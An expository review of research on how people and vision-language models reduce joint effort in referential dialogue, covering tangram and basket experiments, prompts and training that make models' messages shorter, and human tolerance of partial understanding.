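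### Could it be automatic?

Pickering and Garrod's account of dialogue suggests that effort might fall without anyone trying to reduce it. Hearing a word or sentence structure makes it easier to produce soon afterwards, which psychologists call priming. Partners take turns speaking and listening, so each primes the other. They begin to use the same words, which makes them more likely to use the same grammar and to picture the situation in the same way. On this view, they can usually understand each other without considering what the other person knows, and they consider it mainly when something goes wrong.

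Some of the repair data fit this account. About 48% of the listeners' questions repeated part or all of the unclear remark, and Dingemanse and colleagues connect this with how partners align their language. But repeating "a boy?" is also an efficient way to show where the problem is, so a listener trying to save effort might do the same.

Priming explains the other evidence less well. It doesn't explain why a noisy room would make someone choose "Huh?" over "Who?", or why a speaker would begin with a phrase he knows is inadequate. The person who supplied "tentworms" wasn't repeating a word the speaker had just used. The effect of changing partners in Brennan and Clark's experiment is also hard to explain by priming.

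Both accounts can be partly right. A word someone has just heard is easier to find, which lowers what Clark and Brennan call the cost of formulation. So a fall in effort doesn't by itself show that people are trying to reduce it. Stronger evidence comes from cases where someone does something harder, such as asking a specific question, that makes things easier for a partner.

### Whose effort?

Another objection, made by the linguist Bethan Davies in *Least collaborative effort or least individual effort*, is that people do try to save effort, but mostly their own. She points out that changes in how people talk often leave one partner with more to do than the other, and can even make the other partner perform worse. She also thinks that supporters of the collaborative principle have compared it with an unrealistic version of least effort and rely too much on the length of what people say.

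Her complaint about the comparison is fair. Evidence against a theory in which the speaker works alone doesn't show that partners both aim to keep their joint effort low. A selfish speaker would also put less work into a first attempt, and use an inadequate phrase, if someone else could fix it. The predictions about mistakes and misunderstandings are more useful, because correcting yourself or asking a precise question takes effort that you might have left to your partner. Even those aren't decisive, since speakers may correct themselves to avoid looking foolish.

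The complaint about length is also partly right, because a short phrase can take more thought than a long one. Walker's formula counts inferences and retrievals as well as messages, but it can do so only because the partners are programs. Dingemanse and colleagues counted characters, which correlate closely with how long a turn takes to say but not necessarily with how hard it is to think of. The tangram experiment counted turns as well as words. These counts are reasonable evidence that conversations become shorter, but mental effort could follow a different pattern.

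Davies (2006) also tested the idea on real conversations in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, which turned four theories of conversation into specific hypotheses and checked them against the HCRC Map Task Corpus. In these recordings, one person describes a route on a map to a partner who has to draw it on a slightly different map. One of the theories was Clark's, and another was the Principle of Parsimony. Carletta and Mellish (1996), in *Risk-taking and recovery in task-oriented dialogue*, define this principle as the idea that people usually look for the least effort that will produce a satisfactory solution. They apply it to the choice between explaining something carefully and leaving the partner to infer it, at the risk of a misunderstanding.

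That is close to satisficing, and to the choice between a four-word phrase and a 14-word one, but the principle as they state it doesn't specify whose effort matters. Davies's work on the corpus most strongly supported parsimony together with least individual effort. The speakers economised, but each seemed to save their own effort, sometimes at the expense of the conversation and the task.

An uneven division of work wouldn't be enough to support her conclusion. *Let's you do that*, a paper on how partners share the mental work of dialogue, helps to explain why. It contrasts conversations in which each partner has to take in what the other knows before speaking with ones in which each reports what only they know, and it links least collaborative effort to the second kind. If a landmark is missing from the follower's map, the follower can mention this with less effort than it would take the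 person giving directions to check every landmark in advance. The pair then does less work overall, even though the follower does more of the talking.

More importantly, the task sometimes suffered, which can happen even when partners share a goal. *The Challenge of Dialogue* describes partners as having what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls a joint intention, in which each intends the whole activity to happen but neither intends to do it alone. Two people can both want the route on the map to be right and still leave as much of the work as possible to each other.

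Davies's result and the repair study may also describe different parts of a conversation. Dingemanse and colleagues looked at what listeners do once they notice a problem, while a speaker giving directions may cause problems without noticing. The speakers in the repair study were also families and friends in ordinary conversation, who may have more reason to be considerate than people completing a task.

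Changing the slow-mail example shows how to distinguish the two theories. Suppose a repair still takes effort equivalent to 40 words, but only five of them come from the speaker and 35 from the listener. The short phrase then takes the speaker 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 words of effort on average, compared with 14 for the long one. For the pair, the short phrase takes 17 and the long one 15. A speaker minimising her own effort would therefore choose the short phrase, while one minimising joint effort would choose the long one. Neither the tangram experiment nor the repair recordings varied the two partners' effort separately. If speakers gave fuller descriptions when repairs became harder only for their partner, that would be much better evidence that they take the partner's effort into account.

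## Whether models save effort when they refer to the same things again

People will describe a thing in fewer words the second time whether they want to save only their own effort or the pair's. Shortening therefore can't settle the dispute between Davies and Clark, but both would find it hard to explain a pair that never shortens. Several research groups have run the tangram task, or a similar one, with vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. By default, the models mostly kept writing long descriptions.

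### Twelve baskets, four rounds

The fullest comparison is *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, by Zeng, Li, Susan Brennan and colleagues (2026). It follows the 1986 design closely but uses photographs of baskets, which also lack ready-made names. The director saw 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find them among 18 and put them in the same order. The partners could type as many messages as they liked. They played four rounds in the same roles and saw their score after each round, with the baskets reshuffled before the next.

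Of the 89 pairs, 32 were two people, 18 were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 22 had a human director and an AI matcher, and 17 had an AI director and a human matcher. The researchers turned off the model's reasoning, the step-by-step working it can do before replying, so that it would answer at conversational speed. In its instructions, they asked for concise but informative messages and encouraged the partners to confirm each placement.

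| Director and matcher | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round | Change in turns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 80% | +4.0 points | −75 | −4.1 |
| AI, AI | 92% | −5.3 points | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| AI, human | 85% | −15.3 points | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Human, AI | lowest of the four | no reliable change | no reliable change | −5.7 |

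Like the Stanford students, the human pairs wrote less as they went on, and their accuracy rose to over 90%. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". The AI pairs were more accurate than the human pairs at first, but their accuracy fell to 77% by the fourth round. They used about 1,355 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as the human pairs, and 1,384 in the last, or about 115 per basket.

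Those totals include a lot of repetition within each round. One AI director described a picnic basket's open lid and tall central strap as fully in the fourth round as in the first. AI matchers typically repeated the whole description back when they placed a basket, where a human matcher would write "done" or "got it". The models reused words, as people do, but did not shorten their descriptions. About 60% of the content words in an AI director's description had also appeared in its previous description of the same basket.

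When an AI director worked with a human matcher, accuracy collapsed. The director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and the matcher could not make up for that with any amount of effort. The director's descriptions did get shorter, by about 37 content words per round, almost exactly as in the human pairs. But most of the fall came in the second round, and the later descriptions contained more and more new wording, so the shortening may not have been adaptation to the human partner. Some matchers also asked questions at first and then gave up, which would have left the director with fewer details to add.

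Pairs with a human director and an AI matcher used more words and turns than any other pairing. The director's descriptions were only about 100 words per round longer than with a human matcher, so much of the extra text must have come from elsewhere, including the matcher's confirmations. One director adopted the AI's phrase about a rabbit basket's feet and had shortened the description to "the front facing rabbit with feet" by the fourth round, but the AI's confirmation added the red eyes back. People rated their human partners' capability at about 4.7 out of 5 and their AI partners' at about 2.7.

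Zeng and colleagues also tried other settings with AI pairs, running each at most twice. With low, medium and high reasoning, the pairs' accuracy in the fourth round was 92%, 92% and 100%. One basket is worth 8.3 percentage points, so these results could easily change with another run. The researchers saw no evidence of common ground because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but pairs that start at 92% or 100% have little room to improve. The word counts are more informative, and even with reasoning, the pairs used between 1,134 and 1,809 words in the last round.

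Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended at 50% whichever one directed. When GPT-5.2 directed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the pair ended at 8%, but when Claude directed, it reached 63%. The Claude-directed pairs used almost 2,700 words in the first round, the most of any combination, but got only a third of the baskets right in that round. One or two runs are too few to rank the models, but long descriptions clearly didn't guarantee understanding.

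### Why accuracy fell

The fall in accuracy depended on what was in the models' input. In the first experiment, the researchers showed each round's pictures only during that round, because human participants can't look back at old pictures either. But people can remember the pictures, while a model has only its input. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) kept the earlier pictures and results in the input and ran 40 AI pairs for five rounds, some with GPT-5.2 and some with GPT-5.5, then the newest version. Accuracy stayed high, but they had also changed how the matcher saw its own progress, so the earlier pictures may not be the only reason.

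With a general instruction to be concise, GPT-5.2 pairs still averaged 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs 710, and neither model's word count fell much over the five rounds. GPT-5.5 pairs used 43% fewer words than GPT-5.2 pairs, but more than the roughly 450 that human pairs used in their first round. Both models wrote far shorter descriptions when the researchers explicitly told them to.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently* had concluded that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". This is too strong if it means that models get nothing from earlier rounds. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had partners describe 10 tangrams five times each, swapping roles after every description. The matcher couldn't reply and simply chose a figure, after which both partners saw whether the choice was right. Pairs of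 GPT-5 models improved more than the human pairs did:

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Human, human | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 |
| AI, AI | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 |
| Human, AI | 54% to about 70% | in between, ending at about 30 |

The AI pairs scored only 56% in the first block, so they can't have started with a perfect private vocabulary and must have learned something from the earlier rounds. The simplest explanation is that the director kept giving nearly the same description, and the matcher, having seen which figure went with it, only had to recognise the wording. That would make the pair more accurate without giving either partner a reason to shorten the descriptions. The human pairs used what they had learned to become both more accurate and briefer.

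The kind of description may also affect how easily it can be shortened. In the human pairs, 68% of descriptions relied on an analogy, such as a figure looking like an ice skater, compared with 5% in the AI pairs. The models mostly listed shapes and their positions, or mixed the two approaches. An analogy can be shortened to a name, such as "the ice skater", but a list of triangles and where they point has no obvious short form, and a director who drops part of it may drop the detail that identified the figure.

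### Many words, few turns

Whether the models look wasteful depends partly on what one counts. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, used a game called PhotoBook, in which each partner sees three similar photographs and the two have to work out which ones they share. Three older models each played 50 games with copies of themselves. The figures are averages for three rounds:

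| Pair | Score out of 18 | Words | Turns | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 52 |

People took five times as many turns as GPT-4.1 but used fewer than half as many words. They worked out their descriptions together, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs would expect, while the models put nearly everything into the first message. All three models wrote somewhat less in the third round than in the first, but two of them had written more in the second.

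The scores also overstate how well the models understood each other. Partners had to mark each photograph as shared or not, and the models often revealed their answers and then copied one another. In rounds where both partners happened to have the same correct answers, copying could earn a high score even if the pair hadn't established which photographs they shared. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.1 points more out of six in those rounds than in others, while for people the difference was less than a tenth of a point.

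### Shared words without a shared history

Partners who have settled on a description use the same words for it, so researchers often measure how much their vocabulary overlaps. But two strangers describing the same red triangle will also both say "red" and "triangle". Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by building pseudo-dyads, pairs of speakers who were never partners.

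The study started with 45 pairs of GPT-5 models and recordings of 42 human pairs playing a tangram game. One partner described a highlighted piece on a board of 20, and the other had to pick it out. The partners gained a point and swapped roles after a correct guess, but lost two points and tried again after a wrong one. People chose a piece by clicking on it, and models by giving its two-letter tag, which the describer wasn't allowed to mention. Each round covered one piece, whereas a round of the basket task covered 12 baskets.

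To build a pseudo-dyad, the researchers matched a round from one real pair with a round from another pair that had the same target and came at about the same point in the game. Where possible, the two rounds also had similar numbers of turns and the same outcome. The researchers then compared the words of one speaker from each pair. Both speakers had experience of the game, but not with each other. Overlap that comes from agreements between partners should largely disappear in pseudo-dyads, while overlap that comes from the pictures or a common way of talking should remain.

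About one turn in five in the real human pairs contained an expression that both partners used, and the odds of finding one were almost seven times higher than in the spliced pairs, whose partners had never met. For the models, about 98% of turns contained a shared expression in both real and spliced pairs. Without the spliced pairs as a control, the gap between 98% and 20% would have suggested that the models were much better than people at agreeing on words.

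The control is weaker for the models. Their turns averaged about 59 words, compared with seven for people, so almost any turn would contain something shared, and real pairs had no room to score higher than spliced ones. A second measure, of how much shared wording a pair produced over time, showed a modest gap between real and spliced AI pairs in the middle rounds. The spliced AI pairs were also more closely matched than the human ones, because they described the same piece from the same set of boards, while the spliced human pairs only had to describe the same outline, sometimes in a different colour. The control could therefore have missed a small effect of shared history, but not one close to the size of the effect in people.

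Other evidence supports the idea that copies of a model start out alike. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of people and AI agents described one tangram for 40 rounds with changing partners. Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were much more similar to each other than the people's were. The agents also adopted less of their partners' wording in the first half of the game. A group that was three-quarters agents converged on words like "triangle" and "square", while one with only a few agents converged on words like "rabbit" and "sit". Players received a similarity score as feedback, so the experiment provides little evidence about effort, but it does show how copies of a model can share words without having negotiated them.

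The totals Wang and colleagues report also give a measure of effort. The models used 117,026 words over 905 rounds, or about 129 per round, and succeeded in 95.0% of them. The people used 68,187 words over 3,288 rounds, or about 21 per round, roughly a sixth of the models' rate, and succeeded in 99.8%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the models. The human pairs averaged 78 rounds each and the AI pairs only 20, so the human figure includes many late rounds in which people had already shortened their descriptions. The AI guessers were also instructed to explain their choices, which added words, while human guessers picked a piece without saying anything in nearly a third of their rounds. A fairer test compares how many words the describer used the first and second times a piece came up. People went from 29 words to 15, a 47% drop, and the models from 72 to 69, a 4% drop.

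Wang and colleagues report that the models failed more often as the game went on, and they connect this with a failure to use the history that had built up. But the researchers stopped each AI session the first time a describer mentioned a forbidden tag. All 45 sessions ended this way, and there were exactly 45 unsuccessful rounds, so the failures are probably those final rounds. If so, they come late because a failure ended the session, and they show that GPT-5 eventually broke a rule, not that its descriptions had stopped working.

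The models needed about two turns per correct guess throughout. People averaged 3.9 over their first 20 rounds and 2.6 over the whole session, approaching the models' figure only after a lot of practice. A model that uses 72 words in its first description rarely has to answer a question about it.

### Are long descriptions a cheap policy?

Keeping effort high and fixed is the opposite of what people do in these games, but it might still be sensible for a system that can produce words with little effort. Suppose that a 10-word description fails 5% of the time and a 70-word description never fails. The extra 60 words are worth writing only if avoiding a failure is worth more than 60 ÷ 0.05 = 1,200 words of effort. People can usually clear up a misunderstanding in far fewer words, so they should choose the short description and risk a question. If writing a word takes almost no effort and a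 wrong answer still counts against the pair, the long description is better every time, including the fifth time they refer to the same thing.

Imai and colleagues and Jones and colleagues both suggest something like this. Training that rewards success and never penalises length could produce the same habit without the model itself calculating the effort involved. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only to succeed repeated their messages in full, while models trained with a penalty on length shortened them.

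Long descriptions may also help when the reader is another model. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, tested eight newer models as matchers and found that they generally did better with descriptions written by an AI than with ones written by people. On the tangrams, GPT-5.5 scored at least 40 points below human matchers working from human descriptions, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was only six points behind at its best. Some models improved over four rounds as the human descriptions got shorter. So at least some models can follow another pair's shorthand better than their own rare use of shorthand would suggest.

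However, a low-effort policy doesn't explain everything. GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many words as GPT-5.2 under the same instructions, which asked for brevity. Both were accurate, so many of GPT-5.2's words didn't improve accuracy. Repeating a 40-word description back to the director also does little to prevent errors, because an AI matcher can repeat the words perfectly and still pick the wrong basket, as sometimes happened. The repetition seems more like a habit of style than a precaution.

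The word counts also leave out hidden work, so they would not show any saving there. GPT-5 did extensive hidden reasoning in the pseudo-dyad experiment. Even with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 had to fill in a private note about each basket's distinctive features before it wrote a message.

How much effort shorter descriptions save also depends on who reads them. When both partners are programs, long messages may take the pair very little effort, so Clark's principle wouldn't give them much reason to shorten. A person needs real time to read the same message, so a model that took its partner's effort into account should write less for a person than for another model. This is the fourth mark of satisficing, and the mixed pairs come close to testing it but don't isolate it. Jones and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same instructions as the human players, which mentioned only a "partner", so it had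 no clear indication of whether a person would be reading. People wrote longer messages to AI partners than to other people, which could be consideration for a partner that kept getting things wrong or just a way to score more points.

The same experiment offers some evidence on the first mark, whether acceptance depends on quality. An AI director working with an AI matcher was more likely to keep its wording if the last description had succeeded than if it had failed. With a human matcher, there was no reliable difference. But this is evidence about when the director kept its wording, not about how good a description had to be before the matcher accepted it. To test that, researchers would need to give matchers descriptions of varying quality and record which ones they queried.

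The second and third marks are harder to find in these games, because the experiments didn't vary the importance of the baskets or the penalty for asking another question. The rewards in the tangram game were the same in every round, and the people and models typed or talked under fixed conditions. A model with a high standard for understanding would therefore look the same as one that always writes long messages. One way to distinguish them would be to deduct points for each word in some rounds and penalize errors heavily in others. If neither change affected the length of the descriptions, there would be little reason to think that the model was aiming for any standard of "good enough".

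## Prompts and training meant to make models economical partners

A model might keep writing long descriptions because it can't shorten them, or because it has no reason to. Asking it to be brief is one way to find out. Hua and Artzi (2024) tried this in *Talk Less, Interact Better* with five models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. A speaker and a listener saw the same four photographs, and the speaker described each one six times.

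The better models could follow a partner's shorthand when they were the listeners. Hua and Artzi gave them messages that people had written to each other, which got shorter as the game went on. When the photographs appeared once and kept the same labels, GPT-4 and Claude finished at 100% accuracy, about the same as people. That version was easy because a model could learn, without using the pictures, that messages about polka dots go with "Image B". When the labels changed on every turn, GPT-4's accuracy stayed at around 90%. Having the earlier turns helped, since without them its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 83.8% as the messages got shorter.

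As speakers, none of the models became briefer when they had only the rules of the game. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages in later rounds, and the other two mostly repeated themselves. Hua and Artzi then added instructions:

| Added instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Give enough information but no more, and consider how the amount needed may change | Claude and GPT-4 shortened their messages, GPT-4 much less than people do; both kept changing their wording |
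| Make messages shorter and shorter | GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did so, but kept introducing new words |
| Make messages shorter, reuse key words from earlier ones, and stick with the final version | the same three models shortened their messages and settled on stable wording |

New words can cancel out the benefit of a short message. For one photograph, a person went from "dirty truck going towards the bridge" to "dirty truck" and kept using it. Under the second instruction, GPT-4's last three messages for that photograph were "bridge construction", "overpass work" and "concrete mixer". Each is two words long, but the listener has to work out each time how the new words relate to the photograph. Hua and Artzi measured new wording by dividing the number of words added or replaced since the previous message by that message's length. Going from "overpass work" to "concrete mixer" scores 2 ÷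 2 = 1, while only dropping words scores 0.

Three of the models could produce the human pattern in 2024 if someone described it to them in detail, but telling models that words were costly did much less. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, told four models that every token had a cost and that they should use a shorter message if it was enough, but on average their messages hardly got shorter. The cost existed only in the prompt, so a model lost nothing by ignoring it.

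### Principles and orders

Newer models also need detailed instructions. In the basket task, pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 models stayed wordy when they had only a general request to be concise. Zeng and colleagues compared this implicit prompt with an explicit one, in which they told the director to keep descriptions "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to use just one or two words in later rounds unless the partner kept getting it wrong. They explained that the partner was waiting and that each character took half a second to send.

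The explicit prompt reduced the average number of words per round by 63% for GPT-5.2, to about 465, and by 76% for GPT-5.5, to about 173. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 was describing all 12 baskets in about 33 words, using labels such as "bunny red eye", and its pairs were 97.5% accurate. GPT-5.2 pairs were 92.5% accurate in that round, or nearly one wrong basket out of 12. Some errors came from labels like "dark round basket", which didn't distinguish the basket from similar ones.

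It's hard to tell whether the directors were considering their partners, because they had a reason to be brief but were also told to be, and the experiment didn't separate the two. The prompts also differed in how they asked the models to format their answers and check placements, so Zeng and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to the instruction to be brief. Each matcher was also a copy of its director, so both probably tended toward the same labels.

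Jones and colleagues had already tried a similar prompt with human partners. They told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further during the game. A description might start as "leaping dancer" plus details of the head and limbs and end as just "leaping dancer". Messages in the human–AI pairs became about as short as those between people. Accuracy improved slightly over the default prompt, but accuracy and the reuse of words stayed well below the level of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well on both measures.

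The researchers refined the prompt by watching copies of GPT-5 play together, which may have given those pairs an advantage. Even so, human-length messages didn't produce human-level understanding. The matchers couldn't reply, so when a description was too short, they chose wrongly instead of asking for clarification.

### Learning from television scripts

Hua and colleagues wanted models to shorten repeated references without special instructions. They trained two small models, Gemma and Llama, in these steps:

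1. A program searched 2,000 television scripts for phrases that referred to the same thing. In one script, Frasier mentions "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later just "the parade".
2. The researchers turned each later mention into a pair of possible continuations. The preferred one kept the script's short phrase, and the rejected one put the long phrase back. This produced 11,106 pairs.
3. Another 10,135 pairs did the reverse for first mentions, so that the model wouldn't say "the parade" to someone who hadn't heard of it.
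4. The model learned to write a marker before each repeated mention, while a penalty kept the rest of its output close to what it would have written before.
5. Further training made the preferred continuations more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

For a continuation *y* in context *x*, the last step computes r(*x*, *y*) = β log[π(*y* given *x*) / π₀(*y* given *x*)], where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Training minimises σ(r for the rejected continuation) − σ(r for the preferred one), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

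Nothing in this formula represents effort, and no listener takes part in the training. The model learns when scripted characters shorten a phrase, but it isn't penalized when a short phrase would confuse a listener.

The habit did carry over to a different task. In a guessing game, the models described four everyday objects six times each without naming them. Gemma's messages shortened by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and Llama's by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Gemma's description of a kettle went from "The metal thing with the handle that you put water in" to "The pot". The listener, GPT-4o-mini, became more accurate during the game and finished close to the accuracy it reached with the original models' longer messages.

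People got down to 17.3 characters, but that figure leaves out the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions. Those speakers were also wordier and less successful, and Hua and colleagues think they misunderstood the instructions. Still, not everyone becomes economical in these games, and the comparison is only with the people who did.

### Rewarding success and brevity together

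A more direct approach is to reward a model for short messages that work. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru and colleagues had a speaker model and a listener model play a game with four pictures. On each turn, the speaker produced four candidate descriptions, and the listener made a guess for each. The training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess.

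The winner is the description with the fewest words among those that led to a correct guess. Training pairs it with every other candidate that was longer or led to a wrong guess, and makes the winner more likely and the other less likely. If the candidates have 12, 9, 7 and 4 words, and only the four-word one fails, the seven-word description wins against the other three.

Descriptions get shorter during a game even though the procedure never compares a description with earlier ones of the same picture. Both models have the previous turns in context, so a phrase that would have been too vague at the start is more likely to work later, and the shortest successful candidate tends to have fewer words.

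This avoids having to decide how many words an error is worth, but it ignores how hard an error is to fix. In the slow-mail example, the four-word phrase would win 70% of its comparisons with the 14-word one no matter how much effort a repair took, even though that effort determines which phrase is better for the two partners.

With human listeners, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs and 29% shorter with tangrams, while success rates rose by 16% and 27% respectively. By the last time a picture came up, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only for success, so the shorter messages seem to have saved listeners some time. In the photograph games, though, people showed no clear preference between the speakers.

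Rewarding both success and brevity mattered. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, messages grew by 7% during the game, and when they rewarded only brevity, a GPT-5-mini listener's accuracy on photographs fell to near chance. These results support the idea that models are wordy because their usual training doesn't reward brevity, since a fairly simple change to the reward produced the missing behaviour.

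A lack of incentive to be brief may not fully explain how the models behave. Wang and colleagues deliberately did not penalize longer descriptions in their tangram game, and they accept that this could be why GPT-5's descriptions stayed long. But they point out that two partners can write at length and still develop wording of their own, and they found little sign of such wording in the GPT-5 pairs.

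### Counting both partners' effort

A terse description saves the pair no effort if it leads to two questions and a longer explanation. Most of these studies measured only the speaker's words and the listener's accuracy, so they can't rule this out. *Sharing the Cost of Success* (Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2024) and *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) took both partners' effort into account.

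| Study | Pressure to save effort | Measure of the partner's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and Artzi | instructions | none |
| Zeng and colleagues (baskets) | instructions | matcher's messages, within the pair's total words and turns |
| Jones and colleagues | instructions | none |
| Hua and colleagues | examples from scripts | none |
| Vaduguru and colleagues | speaker's words | listener's response time, in tests but not in training |
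| Sadler and colleagues | both partners' actions | follower's actions |
| *Collaborative Theory of Mind* | turns and both partners' words | simulated user's replies |

Sadler and colleagues used small neural networks that learned a single game, so their results don't show how chat models behave. In the game, a guide knows which puzzle piece to pick up but can't move anything, while a follower moves a gripper around the board but can't speak. At each step, the guide's effort is scored as 0 points for silence, 1 for a confirmation or correction, 2 for an order such as "go left" and 3 for a description of the piece. The follower's effort is scored as 0 for waiting, 2 for moving one square and 3 for picking up a piece.

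The score uses the function S(*x*) = 1 − 0.9*x*/T_max, where T_max is the maximum number of steps:

score = ½ × [S(steps taken) + ½ × (S(guide's effort) + S(follower's effort))] ± 1

The last term is +1 for the right piece and −1 otherwise. Both networks receive the same score, so the follower's effort lowers the guide's score as much as the guide's own effort does. The score depends on the sum of their efforts, so dividing the work equally does not raise it.

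The table gives results on the smallest board. Sadler and colleagues report effort per step, averaged over the two partners. Multiplying this average by the number of steps gives a rough figure for the whole game.

| Guide and follower | Success | Steps | Effort per step | Effort per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both follow fixed rules | 100% | 7.16 | 1.36 | 9.7 |
| trained guide, rule-following follower | 100% | 5.19 | 1.51 | 7.8 |
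| the same guide, trained follower | 99% | 6.15 | 1.77 | 10.9 |
| that pair after more training together | 96% | 7.20 | 1.71 | 12.3 |
| both trained together from scratch | 95% | 8.04 | 1.63 | 13.1 |

The guide that trained with a rule-following follower learned to give an order at almost every step. Sadler and colleagues expected the best strategy to be a description at the start, followed by silence unless the follower needed help. More training together led the guide to use more descriptions and more silence, and effort per step fell from 1.77 to 1.71.

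But the games also took longer, so the effort per game rose from about 10.9 to 12.3. Remote control took the least effort per game of any arrangement, even though the guide did so much of the talking. With effort weighted this way, sharing the work more evenly didn't reduce the pair's total effort.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* applies a similar idea to a chat model, Qwen3-8B, which helped a simulated user with maths, coding and writing. Before showing a draft, the model predicts how the user will reply, and it revises the draft if it expects a complaint. It can also ask the user a question. Its reward is:

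reward = task score − 0.01 × (0.5 × turns + 0.1 × user's tokens + 0.4 × assistant's visible tokens)

The task score runs from 0 to 1, and each quantity in the brackets is a fraction of a set maximum, so the penalty is at most a hundredth of the top task score. Yet it reduced the user's replies per conversation from 5.0 to 3.9 on writing tasks, with almost no change in quality, and from 3.0 to 2.6 on coding tasks. Scores on maths and coding were about three points lower with the penalty, though differences of that size could be due to chance.

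Training the model to predict the user's replies saved effort in a way that depended more on the partner. With the penalty unchanged, this training reduced replies by 8% on coding and 17% on writing, and raised task scores. The model fixed some problems before the user had to point them out. Its hidden drafts don't count towards the penalty, so part of the saving comes from replacing the user's work with computation.

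Another way to protect the user is to limit how many questions a model can ask. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) describes training a coding model with a budget for the average number of questions it asks the user. The budget counts individual questions rather than messages, because a model could otherwise pack five questions into one message.

The shortest conversations weren't the most economical. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* also tests a model trained with the same reward but without the drafting and prediction steps. On coding tasks, this model stopped after its first program, so it used few words and required little from the user. When that program failed a test, the average score stayed at 30 out of 100. The model trained with the full method kept working with the user's feedback and reached 46.

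## When understanding is good enough to go on

A short conversation saves effort only if the partners have understood each other by the end of it. Under Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's principle of mutual responsibility, both partners try to establish, by roughly the time the next remark begins, that the listener has understood the last one well enough to meet their grounding criterion. That standard can be very low, as when a party guest hears about a stranger's six children and their families.

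Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs expect people to keep giving signs of understanding, such as nods, when the standard for understanding is low, even if they are only pretending to understand. Partners can also have different standards, as when a parent talks to a child, and a standard can change from one remark to the next. A nod therefore shows that the listener is willing to go on, but not how much she has understood.

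### Letting things pass

The pressure to accept falls mostly on the listener, who wants to be polite as well as save effort. If a speaker says "I just found the keys" in one smooth phrase, he implies that "the keys" is enough, and a listener who asks which keys is telling him that it wasn't. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think she may not ask because she trusts that he will clarify later or that it won't matter.

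Waiting can also be the quickest way to understand. If a sentence begins "Although he doesn't know it yet" and names Harry only at the end, nobody can tell who "he" is until then. Interrupting after the first clause to ask would waste both people's time. A listener who waits hasn't lowered her standard for understanding, but until the sentence ends she behaves just like someone who has.

Rank affects who can ask for clarification. An officer telling off a private can interrupt to have something explained, but the private can't. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite a study of job interviews by Ragan, in which interviewers often broke off to clear something up and applicants never did. The applicants presumably had more to lose from misunderstanding a question, so high stakes don't always make people ask, because the social risk of asking can outweigh the risk of misunderstanding.

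None of this comes from the tangram experiment, where both partners had reason to get every figure right. *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) provides more direct evidence that people let gaps pass. Two pairs of students chatted by instant message at the same time, each pair about its own cartoon of five famous people, and neither pair knew about the other. Four times in 15 minutes, the software switched their partners for 30 seconds, so the students received messages about a cartoon they couldn't see. Afterwards, they had to say whether they thought some of their messages had come from someone else, and won $3 if they were right.

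In one version the pairs looked for differences in colour between their copies of the cartoon, and in the other they discussed which of the famous people they would like to spend a day with. Between 27% and 42% of the students didn't notice the switches, depending on the version and on whether Galantucci and Roberts left out conversations without blatant evidence of a switch. The evidence was usually easy to see. Four other people who read the transcripts mistook only five of the 40 switched conversations for normal ones.

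The true share who missed the switches may be higher. Galantucci and Roberts ran another 20 students without any switches, and six of them said there had been some. In the main experiments, 26 of the 40 students said so, counting those whose answers the researchers set aside as inconsistent. If students who noticed nothing guessed "switched" at the same 30% rate, about six of those 26 were guessing, and only about half of the 40 had noticed. The control group was small, so this is a rough estimate.

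The experiment doesn't show why the students went on. Some may have noticed an odd message and ignored it to be polite, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe. Others may have assumed that the message was relevant and made sense of it without noticing anything odd. The stakes were also low, since the students were only discussing a cartoon with a stranger. Galantucci and Roberts point out that pilots and air traffic controllers, for whom misunderstandings can be dangerous, follow strict protocols. And people do often speak up in ordinary conversation when something is unclear, about once every 1.4 minutes in the recordings that Dingemanse and colleagues made.

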